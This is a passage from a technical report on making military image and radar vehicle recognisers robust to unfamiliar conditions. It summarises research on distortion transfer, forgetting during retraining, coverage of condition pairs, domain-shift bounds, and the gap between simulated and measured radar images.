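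So a repair can need very little data when the failure is narrow and people know exactly what is missing. But an absent class is about the easiest failure to diagnose, and simulated images may vary less than images from a battlefield. The scores also cover only the new class, so they don't show how well the recogniser still found the original one. Opportunistic sensing also can't add targets that soldiers overlook, such as camouflaged vehicles, to the training data, because nobody marks them.

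### Whether a repair for snow helps in fog

Retraining on snow would be much more useful if it also improved recognition in fog. Researchers have studied this kind of carry-over mainly with computer-distorted civilian photographs, because they can then add exactly one condition to the training data and test on another.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained identical networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 classes of object. Each network trained on one type of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or random noise, and was then tested on all of them. Each beat human observers by a large margin on its own distortion, which is good evidence that targeted training can fix a known weakness. On the other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and reduced performance in others. Jatho and Kroll's statement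 that training on one distortion did not improve performance on any other is therefore slightly too strong.

Geirhos and colleagues got their most striking result with two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. The researchers then trained networks on all the distortions except one of these two. These networks became accurate on all eight kinds of image they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

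Human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, coped better than ordinary networks with most of the distortions in the study, though they had surely never seen many of them before. The images alone therefore cannot explain the failure. But the test was severe, because uniform noise seemed to be among the hardest distortions for every network. The researchers never left an easier one, such as blur, out of training to see how the networks would manage.

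Two years later, Rusak and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They took a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned it on photographs with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Their test set, ImageNet-C, contains photographs with 15 types of distortion at five strengths. The table shows the network's accuracy on some of these distortions before and after fine-tuning. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that other researchers had trained to resist deliberate attacks.

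| Distortion in the test | Original network | Fine-tuned on noise | Trained to resist attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 58% | 21% |
| Blur as if through glass | 27% | 38% | 31% |
| Heavy image compression | 53% | 62% | 56% |
| Frost | 38% | 44% | 26% |
| Snow | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| Low contrast | 39% | 39% | 8% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% | 6% |
| Average of all 15 | 39% | 49% | 29% |

Twelve of the 15 distortions are not types of noise. Fine-tuning on noise raised average accuracy on these twelve from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the benefit did carry over. Accuracy improved on nine of them, stayed the same on two, and fell slightly on fog. The average gain was far smaller than the gain on noise itself, which was around 30 points. Accuracy on snow rose by two points.

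Rusak and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2018 study partly to that study's much stronger noise. Noise strength mattered a great deal in their own tests, where a single well-chosen strength gave 47.1% on the twelve other distortions and a mixture of five weaker ones gave 45.2%. But the studies also differed in their training: Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network and kept half of the photographs clean, whereas the 2018 study trained its networks from scratch. Comparing the two studies cannot show how much each difference contributed.

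Mintun and colleagues offered an explanation that accommodates both results: training on one distortion helps with another if the two change the image in similar ways. To measure the similarity, they fed images into a network with and without a distortion and recorded the average change in its internal features. The distance between the added distortions and a test distortion is then

d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

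where f(c) is the average change that the test distortion causes, f(a) is the change caused by one example of the added distortions, and the minimum picks the closest example. Taking the closest example, and not the average one, reflects the finding that a few relevant images in the mixture are enough.

They trained networks on small photographs with all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations, and tested them on 15 distortions. For 12 of these, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a smaller error. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, and networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur, while changing the colours did not help.

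If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on distortions unlike any in the training data. Mintun and colleagues therefore chose ten new distortions that were far from those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. Training with patches of noise reduced error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on the new set. For a version of Rusak and colleagues' method that searches for the most confusing noise, the gain fell from 9.3 points to 3.8. With this version, error fell from 69% to 36% on one noise-like distortion but rose from 49% to 57% on a checkerboard pattern that hid parts of the image. This network's training settings differed somewhat from those of the ordinary network, so small differences in error may have other causes.

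The best method, which combined many kinds of alteration, still reduced the error by 9.4 points on the new set, compared with 17.1 on the old one. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to the variety of alterations, which makes it more likely that one will resemble an unfamiliar distortion. They also found that adding irrelevant alterations does little harm as long as a relevant one is present. This is a reason to retrain on several kinds of bad weather even when the only reported failure was in snow.

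Snow images should help the invented recogniser in fog to the extent that snow and fog change an image in the same way, for instance by washing out contrast. But fog is one of the conditions for which the theory works less well. Mintun and colleagues found that the distance did not predict the error in fog for one of the published methods they examined. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, a method that mixes random alterations of the same photograph raised accuracy at low contrast from 39% to 51%, but raised accuracy in fog by only one percentage point. The developers will therefore have to test in fog, especially since the fog in these experiments was computer-generated.

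All three studies relied mainly on networks that are small by present standards, and their findings about added distortions may not hold for every other way of making a network robust. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that owed their robustness mostly to newer designs or larger training sets. These models did not consistently do worse on unfamiliar distortions than on familiar ones, with errors ranging from 3.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

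### What retraining can damage

A network keeps everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so a change that helps in one condition can do harm in another. Engineers call the loss of earlier abilities forgetting. An invented thermal recogniser shows how it happens. Heavy armour warms and cools slowly, so suppose that parked tanks usually look cooler than trucks by day and warmer by night. The network computes

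s = a·v + b·t

and answers "tank" if s is positive. The shape cue v is right in 80% of images at any hour. The temperature cue t is +1 for a cool vehicle and −1 for a warm one, so it is right in 95% of day images and wrong in 95% of night images. If the cues err independently, training again settles on the logarithm of each cue's odds of being right.

| Training images | a | b | Accuracy by day | Accuracy by night |
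|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 1.4 | 2.9 | 95% | 5% |
| Retrained on night only | 1.4 | −2.9 | 5% | 95% |
| Retrained on half day, half night | 1.4 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Developers who retrained on night images and tested only at night would report a rise in accuracy from 5% to 95%, and might not notice that the recogniser had become useless by day. Replaying day images prevents the collapse, but in this example it lowers daytime accuracy by 15 points, because the network is too simple to tell day from night and must use the same b for both. If it had the time as an input and separate values of b for day and night, it could reach 95% in both.

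Larger networks can often learn to handle different conditions separately, as the 2018 networks did with eight kinds of image, and they then lose less accuracy from replay. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a network with noise added to half of the photographs, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. In the method that searches for confusing noise, the noise keeps changing during training, and a network may forget the earlier kinds. They therefore devoted 30% of each batch to the current noise and 20% to earlier noise, and left the rest clean. Without the earlier noise, average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%, and accuracy on the distortions other than noise fell by 1.2 points.

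Sometimes the old images are not available, for instance because they are classified or belong to a contractor. Developers can then keep a copy of the old network and move each weight only part of the way to its new value:

w = (1 − m)·w_old + m·w_new.

With m = ½, the thermal network's b becomes 0, and the network is right 80% of the time by day and by night, as it was with replay. The halfway point may not work as well in a network with millions of weights, so developers have to try several values of m and test each one on old and new conditions. They therefore still need some old images.

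Fine-tuning can also weaken robustness that the network gained from pretraining. Training on a large, varied collection may have given it features that are useful in fog, but fine-tuning on a few hundred snow images would not penalize the network for losing them. Adding a new class carries a particular risk, because its weights in the last layer usually start at random. In a simplified network, the output is s = h·f·x, where x is the input, f is a weight from pretraining and h is the new weight in the last layer. Each training step changes f by an amount proportional to h. While h is still random, f may therefore move in the wrong direction, and useful features can deteriorate before the last layer has learned to use them. A common precaution is to train the last layer alone until h has a sensible value, and then to train all the layers with small steps.

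Side effects can be much worse than the two points lost in fog. The last column of the table of distortions is for a network trained on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image computed to cause an error. In one test with such attacks, this network was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% for an ordinary network. But its accuracy was only 6% in fog, compared with 46% for the ordinary network, and 60.5% on clean photographs, compared with 75.2%. A buyer who had asked only for resistance to attacks would have received a network that was almost useless in fog. The two networks were trained separately, however, so a short round of fine-tuning might do less harm.

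Developers can avoid forgetting altogether by leaving the old network as it is and training a second one for snow. A selector must then route each image to one of the two networks. That is easy enough for clear skies and heavy snow, but neither network is meant for fog, so the choice for an image of a foggy road would be arbitrary.

Whichever countermeasure the developers use, a retest can reveal damage only in conditions for which they have test images. Rusak and colleagues noticed the loss in fog because their test set included fog. An armed force with no labelled images from fog could lose the same two points, or forty, and find out only once the system was in use.

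## Collecting data across more conditions

Targeted retraining fixes one failure at a time, after it has happened. An armed force that wants to prevent failures has to collect images from many conditions in advance. It can't photograph every vehicle from every angle, on every kind of ground and in all weather, so even "comprehensive" training data is only a sample, and the results depend heavily on how developers choose it.

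### How few conditions contain every pair

Viewing angle, ground, weather, time of day and the state of the vehicle all change an image. If each of these five factors has four levels, such as four kinds of weather, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A more modest aim is to include every pair of levels from different factors, such as snow with woodland, or night with a steep angle. There are ten ways to choose two of the five factors, and each choice gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so there are 160 pairs in all. Each combination contains ten pairs, so covering all of them takes at least 160 / 10 = 16 combinations, and lists of exactly 16 exist.

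A smaller case is easy to check by eye. Three factors at two levels make eight combinations, but these four contain every pair:

- summer, day, desert
- summer, night, woodland
- winter, day, woodland
- winter, night, desert

Software testers call such a list a covering array. Lanus and Freeman (2025) point out in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Adding settings to each factor lengthens it more. Five factors with ten settings each make 100,000 possible combinations, and a covering array needs at least 100 of them to include every pair of settings.

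The type of vehicle also has to be one of the factors. Otherwise every tank in the collection might stand on gravel, and the system could learn to identify tanks by the gravel. With 40 types of vehicle and four other factors at four levels each, there are 10,240 combinations, but 160 well-chosen ones include every pairing of levels from any two factors. Each type then appears four times, with every other factor at a different level each time.

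Covering every pair of conditions still leaves out most larger combinations. The 16 combinations in the first example contain only a quarter of the 640 possible triples, such as snow, woodland and a steep angle together. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) explains that testers of ordinary software accept this gap because a limited number of interactions cause nearly all failures in such software. For neural networks, this is an assumption, and *TestifAI* (2026) describes predicting their behaviour under larger combinations as an open challenge.

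Pairs would be enough if each of a network's internal features were the sum of a base value, an adjustment for snow, another for woodland, and so on. Five factors at four levels would then need one base value and 5 × 3 adjustments, and the 16 combinations would determine all 16 unknowns. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in civilian experiments that a greater variety of combinations, rather than simply more data, pushed image networks towards this additive structure. Two widely used pretrained networks handled new combinations better than chance but imperfectly, which suggests that they had the structure only in part.

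The effects of real conditions don't always add up. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested networks that steer a simulated car. Moving from countryside to city lowered success by about 31% on average, and so did moving from day to night. Both changes together lowered it by about 29%, rather than the sum of 62%, perhaps because street lighting makes edges visible again. The effects of scene and angle can't simply be added in radar images either, because a building's shadow hides a vehicle only at certain angles.

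The clearest test of covering every pair comes from robot control. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. Training on 16 tasks that contained every pair gave 78.2% success on the other 48, while training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall. Training on four tasks that included every object, container and button at least once gave less than 1% success on the rest. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks worked better than training on all 64, because each task got more demonstrations.

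The robot's instructions named the object, container and button separately. A recogniser has to work out from the pixels which parts are vehicle, ground and snow, so it may generalise less well from 16 conditions.

### Coverage measured on aerial images

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a measure for comparing two collections of images. If S is the set of pairs that appear in the training images and T the set that appears in the images from the intended area of use, then

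gap = (number of pairs in T but not in S) / (number of pairs in T).

The gap ranges from 0, when the training images contain every pair the recogniser will have to process, to 1, when they contain none. Calculating it requires a description of each image, such as where and when it was taken, but doesn't require a model.

An early test used aerial images of California, with and without aircraft. *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a set of slides from SERC, a US systems-engineering research centre, reports about 22,000 images from the south of the state and 10,000 from the north. A network trained on the southern images did markedly worse in the north, but one trained on the northern images did no worse in the south. The southern set was larger but less varied. It contained 83% of all possible pairs, compared with 93% for the northern set, according to a presentation by Lanus,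 Lee and Freeman (2024), also entitled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. The southern set lacked 12% of the pairs found in the northern set, while the northern set lacked only 2% of those found in the southern set.

The measure correctly predicted which transfer would fail, while the number of images did not. But this is only one comparison between two collections, and a random guess would be right half the time. A retraining experiment that Lanus and Freeman describe provides better support. Developers added a few images from the new area to the old training set, and accuracy was higher when they chose images that contained missing pairs than when they chose the same number at random.

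The measure's usefulness depends on which factors are listed. Lanus and colleagues therefore looked for the factors that matter in RarePlanes, a collection of satellite photographs of aircraft. They trained networks from scratch on equal-sized sets that each left out one condition, then compared results on test images with and without that condition. Leaving out a type of landscape or an hour of the day clearly affected both precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of aircraft found), with p-values of 0.003 or less. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the factor had no effect. The evidence was weaker for image resolution, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.03. Season appeared to affect only recall, but with ten comparisons, its p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The camera's angle away from the vertical had no detectable effect.

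These images are mostly civilian. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) reports that RarePlanes contains so few military aircraft that the researchers expected networks to struggle with them.

A missing factor can make coverage look better than it is. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 45 degrees, it was right on 49% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training and on 18% of the others. The measure therefore separated easier images from harder ones, but 49% is poor for images that counted as fully covered, and at 90 degrees accuracy on fully covered images was 21%. The list of factors didn't include rotation itself, only a stand-in based on how another network grouped the images. Without the stand-in, the researchers found no relation between coverage and error.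 An armed force that lists angle, ground and weather but forgets camouflage could likewise have a coverage figure near 100% and a recogniser that fails on vehicles under camouflage netting.

### What a bound on the error implies about new data

The mathematics of distribution shift gives another way to judge what extra data can do. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known result in 2010, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes,

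error_use(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½d + λ.

Here error_train is the error rate in the training conditions and error_use is the error rate in the new ones. The divergence d depends on the images and on the kind of classifier. Two classifiers of that kind may disagree at different rates on training images and new images, and ½d is the largest difference between those rates that any pair can produce. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error_train and error_use that a single classifier of that kind can achieve.

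As an example, the invented thermal recogniser from the last section learned from day images that tanks look cool. It was wrong on 5% of day images and 95% of night images. Its two cues, shape and temperature, disagree in 23% of day images and 77% of night images, so ½d, the difference between these rates, is 0.54. The best single rule for both conditions is to rely on shape, which is wrong on 20% of images in each, so λ, the sum of the two error rates, is 0.40. The bound on the night error is therefore 0.05 + 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.99, slightly above the true error of 0.95.

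More day images could reduce only the training error, which was already small. Adding night images until they make up half of the training set halves the divergence term, to 0.27. But no number of images from either time reduces the joint error, λ. Adding the time of day as an input would reduce it to 0.10.

The bound is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. When half the training images are from day and half from night, it is 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.87, although the true error at night is only 0.20. It may be useless for a large network, because if the network is flexible enough to tell training images from new ones every time, ½d can reach 1, and the bound then allows an error of 100%. Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, but estimating λ requires labelled images from the new condition, which an armed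 force usually lacks.

Wang and colleagues derive a related bound for robots that splits the shift into parts due to unfamiliar settings, unfamiliar combinations of familiar settings, and any remaining difference. Covering every pair of settings can reduce the part due to combinations.

### Radar images from unfamiliar angles

Depression angle is convenient to study because the difference between two conditions can be measured in degrees. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, which includes 40 types of vehicle and depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three angles and tested each network on the angles it had not seen. Every network was trained on 230 images of each type, divided equally among its training angles, so adding an angle never added images. The table shows average accuracy by distance from the test angle to the nearest training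 angle.

| Gap to nearest training angle | One training angle | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 57.9% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| 30° | 39.3% | 36.8% | not possible |
| 45° | 26.0% | not possible | not possible |

Across all selections of training angles, accuracy was 71% to 89% at the training angles themselves. It was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45. For a given gap, the number of training angles made almost no difference. Training on both sides of the test angle barely helped. For images at 45 degrees, training at 30 gave 71.0%, and training at both 30 and 60 gave 71.3%. Adding a more distant angle could lower accuracy. Training at 15 and 30 degrees gave only 63.9% at 45, presumably because half the training images now came from a less useful angle.

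This partly answers whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly between angles, a question Lohn's photographs left open. Accuracy falls gradually, but so fast that samples 15 degrees apart are too sparse for reliable recognition. The collection has no angles 5 or 10 degrees apart, so accuracy at those gaps remains unknown.

The gap in degrees is also an imperfect measure of how much two conditions differ. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73%. Networks transferred well between 30 and 45 degrees, with 71% to 72% accuracy in both directions, but none did better than 41.6% at 60. Shaya suggests that shadows, the main reflecting points and layover (the displacement of tall parts of an object towards the radar) change fastest at steep angles. The geometry supports this for layover but not for shadows. On flat ground, a point at height h shifts by h × tan(angle), which is 0.6h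 at 30 degrees, 1.0h at 45 and 1.7h at 60. The length of its shadow, h / tan(angle), changes most at shallow angles, falling from 3.7h at 15 degrees to 1.7h at 30. A collection plan with equal steps in degrees may therefore be too sparse at both steep and shallow angles.

Training at three angles is still better than training at one. Shaya's comparison is for images at a given distance from the training data, and extra angles reduce how many images are far away. If a recogniser met all four angles equally often, his figures imply an average accuracy of roughly 50% to 63% after training at one angle, 65% to 70% after two and 67% to 72% after three. These averages are somewhat too high, because the accuracy at training angles comes from images held back from the training set.

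With 230 images per type, a network trained on three angles saw only about 77 images of each type at each angle. Shaya did not test whether extra angles help when images are plentiful. The scenes also stayed the same, so even the 57% may depend partly on the network's familiarity with them.

### Gaps for a few types of vehicle

A military image library usually has full sets of angles for vehicles that a force owns or can photograph freely, but only a few views of an enemy's newest launcher. Shaya imitated this by using images at two angles for 30 vehicle types and at only one angle for the other ten, while keeping the total at 230 images per type. He ran the experiment four times so that each type was among the ten once.

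| Angle with images of all types | Test angle | Missing types, if no type has images at the test angle | Missing types, if the other 30 do | The other 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Completing the image sets for most vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the rest. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the types with incomplete sets fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in one group of ten it fell to 2.7%, about the same as guessing. The network misidentified 89.5% of their images as one of the 30 types with full sets. These mistakes made up 98% of its errors on the incomplete types, compared with about three-quarters if its errors had been spread evenly across types.

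Shaya's explanation is that the viewing angle had become a cue, like the gravel in the tank example. In training, every image that looked as if it came from 60 degrees showed one of the 30 types, so training favored choosing among those types whenever an image appeared to come from that angle.

This result is a problem for using coverage as a target. Each experiment has 80 pairs of vehicle type and angle. The training set contains half of these pairs when no type has images at the test angle, and 87.5% when 30 types do. Overall accuracy at 60 degrees rises from 22% to about 54% as coverage increases. But recognition becomes less accurate for the types that still have no images at that angle, and the vehicles a force cannot photograph may be the ones it most needs to recognise. Simulated images could fill the gaps if they are realistic enough.

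Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The radar operator knows the angle of each image, so software could calculate the angular distance to the nearest library image of each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst when the distance is large. The software would have to check every plausible type, not just the one the network names, because in the typical error the network names a vehicle with a complete set of images, for which the distance is zero.

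### More places or more images from each place

In studies of driving and robot navigation, variety in the training data clearly helped, which seems to contradict the angle experiment. The largest, *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of people steering small pavement robots over the internet to train 21 control networks, varying the number of places and the amount of recording from each. It tested the networks on real robots at four sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana, all at least 95 kilometres from any place in the training data.

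More recordings from the same places had a negligible effect, and two hours per place already seemed to be enough. More places did help. The failure rate fell in proportion to

N^(−0.229),

where N is the number of places, so doubling the places cut failures by about 15%. There was no sign of levelling off at 64 places, the largest number in this comparison. The formula also shows how expensive the improvement is. Halving the failure rate takes about 20 times as many places. Four test sites are few, and one mix of eight places made the robots spin in circles at the Kenyan site, so the exact exponent is uncertain.

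Mallak and Maalouf report something similar for their simulated car, though the evidence is less clear than their summary suggests. They credit an improvement of 11.8 points to recording 14 drives instead of 5, but the 5 drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. When both sets of drives took place in summer, success in unfamiliar conditions rose from 52.4% to 57.2%. In another experiment, they added night drives in the countryside to daytime ones, and success in the city by day, which neither set contained, rose from 60.6% to 70.1%.

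The weakest of the three studies is Jaiswal (2026), *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*. A network that predicts the movements of road users made smaller prediction errors in Miami and Austin after training on a mixture of two datasets than on the same amount of data from one. But the mixture included other recordings from Miami and Austin, so the test cities weren't new to the network. The network also used vehicle tracks, not images, and Jaiswal measured each network's errors in its own internal features, which may differ in scale between networks.

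One explanation could fit both the pavement robot and radar angle results: a new condition helps only if it brings the training data closer to the images in use. Shaya compared networks at equal distances from the nearest training condition, which would explain why the number of angles didn't matter. Recordings from new streets may reduce the distance to an unfamiliar city, while more hours in the same street don't. The slow rate of improvement also fits. If places differ in D independent ways and developers sample N of them at random, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks as N^(−1/D). If failures are proportional to that distance, an exponent of 0.229 corresponds to D of about 4.4. This is only a consistency check, since nobody measured how far apart the places were.

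Other results don't fit so well. The simulated city by day differed from the countryside by day in one factor and from the countryside by night in two. Adding night drives to the training data therefore didn't reduce the distance to the nearest training condition, yet success rose by almost ten points. For night drives in the countryside with animals on the road, the added data reduced the distance from two changed factors to one, but success fell from 86.2% to 80.8%. Each figure comes from about 100 simulated drives, so chance may explain part of these changes, but counting factors is evidently a crude measure of distance. Mintun and colleagues' method, which measures distance in a network's internal features, might do better.

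In the partial library, the ten missing types had the same training angle in both versions of the experiment, so their distance to the nearest image of their own type did not change, but their distance to images of other types did. A recogniser errs when the wrong type is closer than the right one, and adding data can bring the wrong type closer.

Variety also breaks shortcuts, an effect that distance does not account for. Suomela and colleagues trained some networks on 25 hours of data from a single site, and these tended to ignore the destination and repeat the route they had learned. Memorising one route does not help a network that trains in 64 places. Shaya's extra angles did not have this benefit, because the same ground surrounded the vehicles at every angle. More scenes might therefore help a radar recogniser more than extra angles did. Testing this would require a collection with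 far more than five scenes, and networks trained on the same number of images from different numbers of scenes.

The amount of data per condition also matters. Two hours of recording at four frames a second yields 28,800 frames, but Shaya's networks had as few as 77 images of each vehicle at a given angle. A developer who already has plenty of images from each place should use the next flight to record a new one, but a developer with only a few dozen images per vehicle may lose more than they gain by dividing them among more conditions. Because the difference between two angles can be measured, flights should be spaced more closely over the range of angles where the image changes fastest.

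### Algorithms designed for unfamiliar conditions

Researchers have also tried to get more from the conditions they already have, using domain generalisation methods that take into account which condition each training image came from. Plain training minimises the average error over all the images. A common alternative minimises the error in whichever training condition currently has the highest error. Another adds a penalty like the one Peng and colleagues used, but for differences between the network's internal features in different training conditions. This penalty is meant to reduce the divergence in Ben-David's bound. But it can only make the features more alike across the training conditions, which don't include the condition in which the recogniser will work. If the penalty is weighted too heavily, the network may also discard features it needs to tell the vehicles apart.

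For years, papers reported steady gains from such methods. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested those gains in their 2020 paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They used seven civilian image collections, some of which show the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings and sketches. They left one condition out of training at a time and gave every method the same network and the same effort in choosing its settings. No specialised method beat plain training by more than about one percentage point on average. Much of the earlier advantage had apparently come from comparing carefully tuned new methods with poorly tuned old ones.

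They also showed that the choice of settings contributes to the problem. A developer who picks the settings that work best on the test condition has used information that won't be available in the field. Tuning on the training conditions avoids this, but may favour a network that relies on shortcuts specific to those conditions.

More recent results for radar images look better but are harder to interpret. HDANet did best on ATRNet-STAR's change of scene, but it differs from the other networks in more than its training method, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. Peng and colleagues compared the same networks with and without their treatment and found that it removed most of the performance loss on new ground. However, they knew in advance that the ground was the problem. General methods are given only the condition each image came from, so they have to learn what to ignore.

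## Synthetic and altered images

Images of enemy equipment are scarce. Radar images are especially scarce because someone must fly an antenna past the target to make each one. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a US collection of radar images, suggests that researchers still relied on MSTAR when it was more than 20 years old because new images were expensive to collect. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) notes that owners seldom release such collections, partly because the data are sensitive. Many developers therefore generate training images on a computer. They need a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, which they can download for common types. They know the correct label of every image in advance.

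### What each method can vary

Developers can alter real images, create new ones from a model of the vehicle, or train a network to generate them.

| Method | What goes in | What it varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering real images | labelled images | ground, brightness, noise, position in the frame | the vehicle's appearance from that angle |
| Rendering | 3D model, surface properties, camera settings | viewpoint, distance, lighting, background | shape and materials, unless someone edits them |
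| Radar simulation | 3D model, electrical properties of surfaces, radar settings | angles, ground, resolution, noise | echoes that the simulator leaves out |
| Scene randomisation | a renderer or simulator, and a range for each setting | every setting on the list, at random | everything not on the list |
| Learned generation | a large set of example images | whatever varies among the examples | whatever the examples lack |

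Altering real images, as with Geng and colleagues' pasted backgrounds, is the cheapest method. But no alteration can turn a picture of a vehicle's front into a reliable picture of its side. Some changes that are harmless in photographs also make radar images unrealistic. A radar shadow always points away from the antenna, so turning the image by 90 degrees produces one that the radar could not have taken.

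Rendering and radar simulation can show a side of an object that is missing from the real images, provided the 3D model is accurate. Scene randomisation, which comes from robotics, uses the same tools but changes the settings at random for each image, sometimes beyond what is realistic. The aim is to make the simulated images so varied that real ones fall within their range.

### Training on simulated radar, testing on measured radar

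A radar simulator starts with a 3D model made of small flat facets, each with a material that determines how strongly it reflects. It follows rays from the antenna as they bounce between the facets and the ground, and adds up the waves that return. Because waves can reinforce or cancel each other, it has to track their phase as well as their strength. It then blurs the result to the resolution of the real radar and adds noise.

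Each step of the simulation simplifies something. According to the SAMPLE article, the simulated ground is flat apart from random roughness and has nothing on it, whereas real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and different soils. The simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. Solving the wave equations exactly would take too long, so the simulator uses approximations. Engineers call the resulting difference between simulated and measured images the synthetic-to-measured gap.

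The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 to help researchers study this gap. It pairs 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle types with simulated images taken from the same angles. To remove other differences, its makers adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment of their 3D models to match photographs and notes from the original collection. The radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch in the wrong position could change the echo.

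In the usual test, a network trains on simulated images at depression angles of 14 to 16 degrees and must then recognise vehicles in measured images at 17 degrees. An ordinary network scores about 64%. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) looked for training techniques that would raise this score. One combination scored 91% by adding noise to the images, switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and setting the target for the correct class slightly below 100% (label smoothing). Averaging several networks raised the best results to almost 95%. They also tried adversarial training, which makes small changes to each training image, chosen to increase the network's error.

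These results seemed to show that simulation could nearly replace measurement, but Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, 2022) suspected that the test was too easy. They work for Scalian, a French company that develops a radar simulator called MOCEM for the defence ministry. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image to line the vehicle up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and his colleagues undid the shifts and added measured images of other variants of two vehicles, the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry carrier. In a harder test, they simulated the ten MSTAR vehicles from downloaded 3D models and tested the networks on measured images taken from all directions.

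| Technique added to ordinary training | SAMPLE as published | Vehicles off-centre, extra variants | Same, after training with random shifts | Downloaded models, MSTAR test, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 39.7% | 47.8% | 54.5% |
| Noise, dropout, label smoothing | 91.1% | 47.9% | 54.8% | 31.4% |
| Noise, dropout, adversarial training | 89.5% | 47.0% | 66.1% | 36.9% |

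The best technique on the published test lost 43 points after changes that any real deployment would involve, even though the 3D models still matched the measured vehicles for three-quarters of the simulated images. Randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels recovered some of the loss. The techniques rank differently in the last column, where adversarial training alone did best and the combination that scored 91% on SAMPLE did worse than ordinary training. A developer who chose by SAMPLE score would therefore have chosen badly for the harder test. Training appeared to go well in every case, so only the measured images revealed the problem.

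### How developers narrow the gap

The downloaded models had many small errors. The model of the ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and lacked a front winch and rear bumper, and the T-72's turret pointed in a different direction from the real one in some of the measured images. Camus and his co-authors left these errors in, because an army modelling an enemy vehicle would make similar ones. They tried instead to make the network less sensitive to details.

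For every image in every round of training, they drew new values for the radar's resolution, its noise, the brightness and texture of the ground, and the vehicle's position in the frame. They also erased half of the vehicle's brightest points at random. They then altered each image x by adversarial training, using

x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖,

where g is the direction in which a change of pixel values raises the network's error fastest and ε limits the size of the change. A network that relies on faint details peculiar to the simulator will find those details altered, so it has reason to prefer stronger cues.

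They also measured how much each step contributed. With random shifts alone, a network scored 25.5% when the simulated ground was much too dark and 43.1% when its brightness was close to that of the real ground. Randomising the ground and the other settings raised the score to 50.5%, so training on a wide range of settings worked better than estimating the real ground's brightness well. Adversarial training raised it to 66.7%, and a larger network and averaging brought it to 75.3%. But adversarial training had left Rusak and colleagues' comparison network almost useless in fog, so its value depends heavily on which distribution shift the recogniser will encounter.

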